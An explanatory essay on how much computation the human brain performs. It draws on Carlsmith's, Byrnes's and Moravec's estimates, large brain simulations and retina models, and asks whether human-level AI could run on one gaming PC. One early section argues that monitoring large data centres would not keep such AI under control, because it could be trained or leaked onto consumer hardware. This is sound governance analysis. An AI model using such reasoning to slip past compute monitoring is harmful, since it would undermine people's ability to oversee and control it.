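# How much computation the human brain does, and whether human-level AI could run on small hardware

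## The argument and the quantities it rests on

People who estimate the human brain's computing power convert the activity of its cells into the units used for computer chips, chiefly arithmetic operations per second. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used such estimates to forecast when computers would match the brain, as Carlsmith recounts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). People have since also used them in arguments about whether governments could control advanced AI. If a small computer can do as much computation as a brain, an AI as capable as a person might run on one, and nobody can monitor every small computer in the world.

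In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics chip, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

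Byrnes gives the looser claim only ten percentage points more, even though it allows for a mind five times slower and a decade of better chips. Most of his remaining doubt is therefore about being wrong by a wide margin. He thinks an error of a factor of a thousand or more would most likely arise because AI researchers overlook some principle by which the brain saves computation, make up for it with brute force, and still haven't found it years later. He lowered his odds a little after criticism from Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI hardware. In June 2024 he corrected two mistakes about memory in the essay but stood by the odds.

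AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do the intellectual work a capable human can, including learning new fields. Byrnes sets a higher standard for "human-level" AI, which must be able to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. His odds apply about three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known, once people have had time to make it run efficiently. They leave open when anyone will find the method, and they are compatible with a first version that fills a data centre.

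A different definition of human-level AI can give a very different number. The median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that human-parity AI would need 3 × 10^17 operations per second five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 times the speed Byrnes assumes for the gaming chip, even though the Metaculus test is much easier than his standard of an AI with von Neumann's ability. Byrnes suggests that a scaled-up language model might pass the Metaculus test by brute force and be enormous, whereas an AI that met his standard would need new ideas.

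Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, had guessed far lower than either. In a late 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said he would not be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. He did not base this guess on the brain, and had argued earlier in the conversation that anyone who learned how an AGI works would stop trusting biological comparisons as a guide to its computing needs.

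### From one brain to the limits of monitoring

Byrnes gives several reasons for caring about the number, and the first is political. Some people hope that regulation and monitoring will keep anyone from building a dangerous AGI. That hope looks better if an AGI needs thousands of high-end chips than if it needs one PC. Spelled out, the reasoning has six steps:

1. The brain performs about X operations per second.
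2. With the right software, a machine needs no more than that to do the same intellectual work.
3. Memory, and the links between chips, are no obstacle.
4. Hardware of that size is cheap and common.
5. People can also train such systems on it, or else systems trained elsewhere will leak.
6. So monitoring large data centres would not be enough.

Byrnes takes 10^14 as a safe upper figure for X. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible.

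Carlsmith's estimates describe hardware that would be big enough with the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. The estimates are not minimums, because there may be ways to do the brain's tasks with less computation than the brain uses. Some people expect AI to beat the brain's efficiency easily, because evolution hardly selected for writing code or inventing technology. Others expect AI to be less efficient than the brain for a long time, because evolution gave the brain finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view, because he thinks a small team could find whatever tuning matters by trial and error. But he also thinks that leaving out the brain's irrelevant work, such as processing smells, would reduce the computation by only a factor of two, perhaps.

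Byrnes and Cannell disagree about memory. Cannell replied under Byrnes's essay that memory would limit how fast a gaming chip could run a network with as many connections as the brain, and that such a network would need about a hundred RTX 4090s.

It is easier to show that the hardware is common. Byrnes reports that people had apparently bought 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly for gaming PCs. People can also rent larger, data-centre chips. The H100 is available on demand, billed by the minute and without a contract, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a seller's page.

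In 2023, Byrnes leaned towards thinking that a gaming PC might be enough to train an AGI, but he argued that this hardly mattered. Even if only a few closely watched organisations could train one from scratch, the finished system would eventually reach the dark web, and adapting a stolen copy takes far less computation than making a new one. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, went further and guessed that one consumer gaming chip would be enough for both training and running an AGI, once somebody finds a new kind of learning algorithm to replace today's language models. He expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then build such a system, and that a government would be only marginally better off for knowing the location of every giant data centre and the code running in it.

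Training on small hardware would support the conclusion more strongly than leaks would. If anyone can train an AGI on a gaming PC, monitoring data centres won't catch them. Monitors at least have a chance to stop the first system before it leaks if training it takes a giant data centre.

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't matter, because bigger machines will presumably run smarter AI, so responsible organisations with data centres should keep their advantage over a careless person with a PC. Byrnes answers that an AI's ability to start a pandemic depends on its own capability, and that a better AI elsewhere helps only if its owners use it to protect everyone. He doubts they would, and points to the failure to ban gain-of-function research, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. His reply is partly persuasive, but it assumes that one or a few AIs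 of von Neumann's ability could carry out such an attack. If the attack took thousands of them, the attacker would need a data centre.

Another objection is that the first AGIs will be so inefficient that they barely fit on the world's largest clusters, and that we should plan for those. Byrnes isn't convinced, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a startup or a university group might well work out how to build AGI first.

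The argument does not depend on an exact value of X. A tenfold error in the brain estimates changes little, but a thousandfold error changes the conclusion. If the true requirement is ten RTX 4090s, they draw 4.5 kilowatts at full power and fit in a spare room. Cannell's hundred would draw 45 kilowatts, which is awkward but still within a small firm's means. A thousand would draw 450 kilowatts and amount to a small data centre.

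### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. As Carlsmith describes it, a typical neuron has a main body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. When the voltage across the neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon splits at its far end into branches, which meet other cells at synapses. A spike can release chemicals there that cross a thin gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, making that neuron more or less likely to spike.

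Neuroscientists often use a single number, the synaptic weight, to summarise the expected size of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron. The weight changes with past activity on both sides of the synapse. Many researchers think the brain stores what it learns in these changes, though some look elsewhere, such as in gene activity. A spike arriving at a synapse is the basic event by which one neuron affects another, so it is the natural thing to count when estimating how much computation the brain does.

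The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, matters most for the argument because it handles much of language, perception and planning. It holds about 20 billion of the brain's neurons. Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, "basically the secret sauce of human intelligence". Many axons stay within one area of the cortex, while others link two areas. These long-range connections are the brain's nearest counterpart to the cables between chips.

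Biologists mostly agree on the brain's anatomy but don't know what the cells compute with it. They have had a map of the connections in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in the simulation, and they found interesting patterns but no useful account of how the chip processes information. All this makes Carlsmith pessimistic about how robust any estimate of the brain's computation can be.

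### What a chip can run short of

Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it does each second. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, multiplication or similar operation on two decimal numbers. The speed depends on the precision, because chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. AI commonly uses 16 bits per number.

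A chip is limited by its memory and bandwidth as well as by how fast it does arithmetic. Memory size is the amount of data the chip can hold, memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can read from that memory, and link bandwidth is the rate at which data can pass between chips. Carlsmith warns that nobody can tell from a FLOP/s estimate alone which computers would match a brain, because memory or bandwidth may run out first. His example is Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights in his brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

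The two reference chips are the RTX 4090, which is the gaming chip in Byrnes's estimate, and the H100, which is widely used in AI data centres. The figures for the RTX 4090 come from NVIDIA's paper on the chip's design, and those for the H100 come from NVIDIA's product page. NVIDIA (2022) gives the speed of the RTX 4090's type of link. Each chip's link speed is the sum of the speeds in both directions.

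| | RTX 4090 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Memory size | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Link bandwidth | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 700 W |

Published speeds for these chips can mislead by a factor of two. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 16 bits, but that speed is for networks with zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary dense arithmetic runs at half the rate. Byrnes gives 83 trillion for the RTX 4090, which is the speed of its general-purpose cores. The table uses the speed of its tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices and are twice as fast. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes it a convenient unit for comparing chips. An RTX 4090 is about a sixth of an H100-equivalent.

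The H100 can do six times as much arithmetic per second as the RTX 4090, a gaming chip, and has a little over three times the memory and memory bandwidth and fourteen times the link bandwidth. A single RTX 4090 is respectable by data-centre standards, but a group of them is a much poorer substitute for a group of H100s because data moves between the chips much more slowly.

A chip may do arithmetic much faster than it can read the data it needs. Suppose an AI system consists of eight billion numbers at two bytes each, 16 GB in all, which fits in the RTX 4090's memory. To take one step, the chip must read every number once and do one multiplication and one addition with it. The arithmetic comes to 16 billion FLOP and takes a tenth of a millisecond, while reading the numbers takes 16 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would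 save almost no time. A company with many users gets around this by reading each number once and applying it to a hundred requests together. A single AI working through one train of thought on one PC has no other requests to combine with its own. If the system took up 40 GB, its owner would also have to split it over two cards, and data would move between them about sixteen times more slowly than either card reads its own memory.

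### Running and training

Training is the computation that produces an AI system, and running the system means using the finished product. To run it at human speed, a machine must sustain a certain rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s. Training takes a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, which even a slow machine can complete given enough time and memory.

Training a model can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At its peak speed, an RTX 4090 could classify the image in less than a tenth of a millisecond and finish the whole training run in about 17 hours. A training run a million times larger would take the same card 1,900 years, so finishing it within a few months would require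 several thousand cards.

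## Estimates from counting synapses and spikes

The usual way to estimate how much the brain computes is to count how often spikes arrive at synapses and assume some number of operations for each arrival. Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this kind from 1989 to 2017, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. They differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Because all nine share the same method, they are not independent evidence, and an error in the method would make them all wrong.

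The method assumes that events inside a cell can affect what a person says or does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore leave out most of the chemistry inside the cells. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed to model a spike's effect on the next neuron, whether a neuron fires, learning, and the brain's other kinds of signal.

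### Carlsmith's three factors

For the effect of spikes on the next neuron, Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses, the spikes arriving at each one per second, and the FLOP needed per arriving spike:

- Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapse count comes from textbook figures of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and roughly 10^11 neurons. Nobody has a precise count, because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

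Most recordings from living animals show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on energy use. In 2003 Lennie calculated how much energy spikes take in the cortex and estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 with assumptions that all understate the energy needed. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings probably overstate the average, because researchers tend to find active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire.

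The low figure of 1 FLOP comes from treating an arriving spike as a single addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most studies find that a synapse's strength carries about five bits of information or fewer. The high figure of 100 FLOP builds on a 2010 estimate by Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The other 60 FLOP allow for anything else that might matter. For example, a spike triggers the release of chemicals only some of the time, and the brain might use that randomness in complicated ways.

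These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, they make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, a figure that must still be multiplied by the number of operations per update. Counting time steps instead of spikes therefore changes the estimate more than any of the three factors does.

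### Firing, learning and other signals

The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so working out when neurons fire might seem a minor cost. But a program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, while an average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. That roughly makes up for the smaller number of neurons. The cost then depends on how much biological detail the model of a neuron includes:

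| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from artificial neural networks, which outputs its summed input if that is positive | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

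Carlsmith uses the bottom row as a high estimate and considers it more than enough. Simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well. In one review, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the large neurons that make up much of the cortex. But these results come from cells in a dish, and the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where much extra computation might happen.

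Dendrites can process signals as well as carry them, because inputs that arrive close together on one branch can reinforce each other. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why this shouldn't add much computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear operation that takes 10 FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP in total. If it instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear operation before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of such operations can't exceed the number of inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

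The argument works only if the program already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts only spikes. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike per second, gets an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If it also has 100 branches that each need a 10-FLOP operation every millisecond, the computation increases a thousandfold. A program might reduce this by updating the branches less often, but nobody knows whether it would still capture what matters.

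For learning, Carlsmith again allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method that trains today's neural networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi, which gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Some changes, such as growing new synapses, happen so rarely that they add almost no computation. But neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain might also adjust individual ion channels, which far outnumber synapses.

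Carlsmith adds no computation for the brain's other signals. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of neurons, and a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, each use only around 3% as much energy as a neuron. Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss, because a program might have to update them at every time step. They would then dominate the total computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith sets them aside mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor.

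Adding the budgets for transmission, firing and learning would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith considers the extra factor of three false precision and keeps 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100, is enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both are rough judgements, and Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured low numbers.

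### Byrnes's lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses the low end of Carlsmith's range for two of the three factors and leans toward the low end for the third.

He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15. He traces the higher figure to a number that the neuroscientist Henry Markram gave without explanation in a talk, and to a calculation that rounds up several quantities and assumes every neuron has thousands of synapses, as cortical pyramidal cells do. This criticism seems right, because about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses each.

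He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. The relevant average is over synapses, so neurons with more synapses count for more. The fastest-firing neurons are mostly small, so they count for little. He still allows for the higher rate and estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses per second.

Finally, he allows 1 FLOP per spike. He cites a paper on pyramidal cells, which he reads as showing that dendrites carry out "just some ANDs and ORs", logical operations far simpler than a FLOP. He strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too, so he treats this evidence as only suggestive. Multiplying the three factors gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, a little more than half the peak speed of an RTX 4090.

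The count of arriving spikes is the most certain part of this estimate. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second then gives 3 to 5 × 10^13 arriving spikes per second, and the deliberately generous rate of 0.94 gives 1.7 to 3 × 10^14. Byrnes's ceiling might therefore be too low by a factor of three, which hardly affects the argument.

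The amount of computation per spike is much less certain, and Byrnes's estimate leaves out the computation needed to determine when neurons fire. Izhikevich's model alone would take 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, thirteen times Byrnes's total. Adding 10^14 FLOP/s for the arriving spikes and a simple learning rule that takes 3 to 5 FLOP per spike brings the total to just under 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about eleven RTX 4090s at full speed. The total stays near 10^14 FLOP/s only if a much cruder model of the neuron is good enough.

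Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 could be high enough to cover such omissions. He would feel comfortable dividing it by about another 100, because engineers who understood the brain's learning algorithm would program it directly instead of simulating neurons. He offers this factor "without justification" and leaves it out of the estimate, which he therefore considers very conservative. He also expects that somewhat less computation would be needed because evolution has had little time to adapt the brain to science, but he doesn't quantify this. If the factor of 100 is sound, a fraction of one card would be enough instead of eleven.

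### Evidence for much higher numbers

The most striking evidence on the other side is a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith describes. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Fully connected networks failed, even when they were deep and wide. A network of a different design, with seven layers of 128 channels each, succeeded, explaining 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

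Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to the local voltage as well as the chemical signal and have long-lasting effects. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith uses the large network's dimensions to estimate how much computation it needs. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. The total is roughly 10 million multiplications per millisecond of simulated time, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s counting the additions. An RTX 4090 at full speed could simulate about 8,000 such neurons in real time. Simulating 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or twelve million cards.

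If every neuron needed that much computation, nobody could hide a human-level AI. But the study is weak evidence for a number that high. The network reproduces the behavior of another computer model under random input, and nobody knows how closely that model matches a living neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues present their network's size as an upper limit and think a smaller one may well exist. They also required the network to match the exact voltage and individual spikes, although much of the brain may use only the rate of firing. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues set a less exacting target, and a network with only two layers explained 94% of the variance in a detailed model of a pyramidal cell.

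A more basic problem is that the computation needed to predict a neuron doesn't measure how much the neuron itself computes. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this problem: teach a living pyramidal cell to do something their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons are powerful computers. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Carlsmith regards the study as a sign of possible hidden complexity and still considers dendrites the largest uncertainty about how much computation firing takes.

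Higher numbers also come from people who want to copy a brain in software. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what this would take at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports several of their figures:

| What the program tracks | FLOP/s | H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 1,000 |
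| Metabolome, the small molecules in each cell | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 1 trillion |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, and the workshop's attendees were not a fair sample of neuroscientists. Carlsmith considers the estimates very rough. By the method Sandberg and Bostrom use elsewhere in their table, the figure for spiking neurons should be 10^19 FLOP per second, which is 10^15 synapses times a thousand time steps per second times 10 FLOP per step. Carlsmith's own figures for transmission are far lower, mainly because he counts only the moments when a spike arrives.

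### Simulations with as many neurons as a brain

Several groups have now run very large simulations. In November 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues described a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues) described a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

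The human-sized model had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model but used only about three times as many FLOP/s, largely because its neurons are much simpler. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold. Feng and colleagues set the connections between small regions from brain scans, but drew the individual synapses from random distributions and kept them fixed. This let them save memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time it fired, which wouldn't work if learning had changed the synapses. They use the model to compare normal resting activity with epilepsy, and it doesn't perform any tasks.

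Feng and colleagues report that the main computation took about 2,900 seconds but not how much brain activity it covered, so it is unclear how much slower than a living brain the model runs. An older simulation of similar size, by Lu and colleagues, modeled 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Even if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, running that simulation in real time would take 0.9 to 1.7 million chips.

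That is far more hardware than one H100, but it doesn't refute Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, because these simulations use little of the hardware's capacity for arithmetic. The human-sized model used about 1% of the 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s that LineShine's 18,432 nodes can in principle do. Spikes travel between processors in messages that average 357 bytes, but the network needs messages of several thousand bytes to work efficiently. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. Carlsmith assumes that both are plentiful, so simulating a brain neuron by neuron on today's chips would take vastly more hardware than the FLOP/s estimate suggests.

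### Copying the hardware or rewriting the program

Byrnes would answer that human-level AI doesn't require simulating a brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as the original through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A human-level AI only needs to be as capable as a human, so its internal causes can differ.

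Byrnes illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few steps. It can also simulate the calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires as it multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more computation.

His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce the console perfectly in software struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less accurate emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs. Some games needed special patches and the picture wasn't always identical, but the games were recognisably the same. Measured crudely by clock speed, giving up perfect accuracy reduced the computing power needed by a factor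 of about 120.

Carlsmith gives a similar example with a larger gap. Suppose someone who didn't understand a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, estimated its computing power by counting 1 FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 ticks per second, they would get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip does about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

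These examples show that counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate the useful work it does. They don't show how large the overstatement is for the brain, because in each case people already knew what the machine was for. The programmers of the rough Nintendo emulators knew the console's instructions and could test their work by running games. If a game broke because they had left out something important, they wrote a patch. Neuroscientists mostly don't know what task a given circuit performs, so they can't tell which details are safe to drop. The rough emulators also still needed a processor about eight times faster than the console's own, so they saved computation only relative to the perfect emulator, not relative to the console.

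The same reduction could also be counted twice. Allowing 1 FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse already simplifies the synapse heavily. Going from a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, at 10^17 FLOP/s, to Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s removes a factor of a thousand, and most of what it removes is biological detail, which corresponds to the transistors in the calculator example. Justifying another factor of 100 requires showing that most arriving spikes do no useful work of their own, not just that neurons are complicated and algorithms are simple. In artificial neural networks, each connection's multiplication and addition are part of the algorithm itself. If the brain's synapses play the same role, there may be little left to remove. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources.

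Some evidence points towards redundancy. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the combined activity often varies along only about ten dimensions, which suggests that large groups of cells carry the same few quantities. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may need many of them to do a job that a reliable chip could do once. Carlsmith says he would put this possibility first on a list for further investigation, and it could lower the estimates by a lot. But the tasks that researchers give laboratory animals are very simple, and the activity might vary along more dimensions during harder tasks.

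A few small circuits offer a more direct test, because researchers know what they are for. In locusts, one neuron helps the animal jump away from approaching objects, and it seems to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do that in a handful of operations. About 30 neurons generate the rhythms that move the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and a program could probably produce a similar rhythm without modelling neurons at all. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautions that its biological detail helps it switch smoothly between rhythms, and that most computer models fail to capture this switching. A program that reproduces one steady rhythm may therefore leave out part of what the circuit does.

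Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies to learn which details matter, because researchers can combine a wiring diagram with recordings and molecular data from the same animal. A single graphics chip can already simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. Researchers could remove detail from such a model step by step until its behaviour no longer matches the animal's. This would replace Byrnes's factor of 100 with a measured number, at least for a fly. To apply that number to people, they would still have to show that the human cortex is about as redundant as a fly's brain, and for most of the cortex they don't yet know what a program that uses less computation would have to reproduce.

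## Estimates from working programs and from energy limits

Estimating the brain's computation from spike counts requires a guess about how much computation each spike represents. Researchers can avoid that guess if a computer program already does the same job as some part of the brain. They measure how many operations per second the program needs, estimate what fraction of the brain does that job, and scale up. For example, if the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s and the matching tissue is a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s.

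### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output leaves through about a million fibres, and each fibre signals differences in light over space or time in one small patch of the image. The retina therefore looks for edges and motion at a million points, about ten times per second. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in similar video. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, multiplied these figures and scaled up by volume:

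- Retina: 10^6 points × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second)
- Whole brain, about 100,000 times larger: 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec predicted that cheap machines of this speed would arrive in the 2020s. The RTX 4090's peak of 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s is a little above this speed, though an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same.

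Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, is 1,000 per second for each neuron. He concedes that this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His figure already assumes that programmers have written very efficient programs to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, instead of simulating each neuron.

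Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures agree. But the comparison adds almost no support for the estimate, because nobody has measured that efficiency and other tasks would give very different ones. Moravec himself rates people's ability at general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, which would be an efficiency below one part in 10^14.

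The scaling factor is also uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a square centimetre. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's measurements of 25 square centimetres in area and 0.16 millimetres in thickness. These make the brain only about 4,000 times larger than the retina, which cuts the estimate to 4 × 10^12. Anders Sandberg would scale by the number of neurons, which lowers the estimate further. Moravec objects that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them exaggerates the retina's share of the brain.

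His figure for the retina is probably too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't come, adjust to changes in brightness, and suppress vision while the eye jumps.

### Networks that predict the retina's output

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, whose fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Carlsmith calculates how much computation two of these networks use.

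Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used salamander cells and natural images. Their network's predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the cells' responses, compared with 0.8 for the cells' own reliability. A network of this kind that predicted 2,500 cells at once would need about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^7 per cell. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells and captured about 80% of the explainable variation. Their network needs about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith is unsure how many cells could share the network and assumes one.

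With a million ganglion cells, a whole retina would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith scales all three estimates up to the brain in several ways:

| Scaled by | Factor | From Moravec | From the salamander network | From the primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
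| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The estimates all start from the same organ but differ by a factor of up to 100 million. One RTX 4090 would be more than enough for the lowest estimate, while the highest would require about 600,000 of them.

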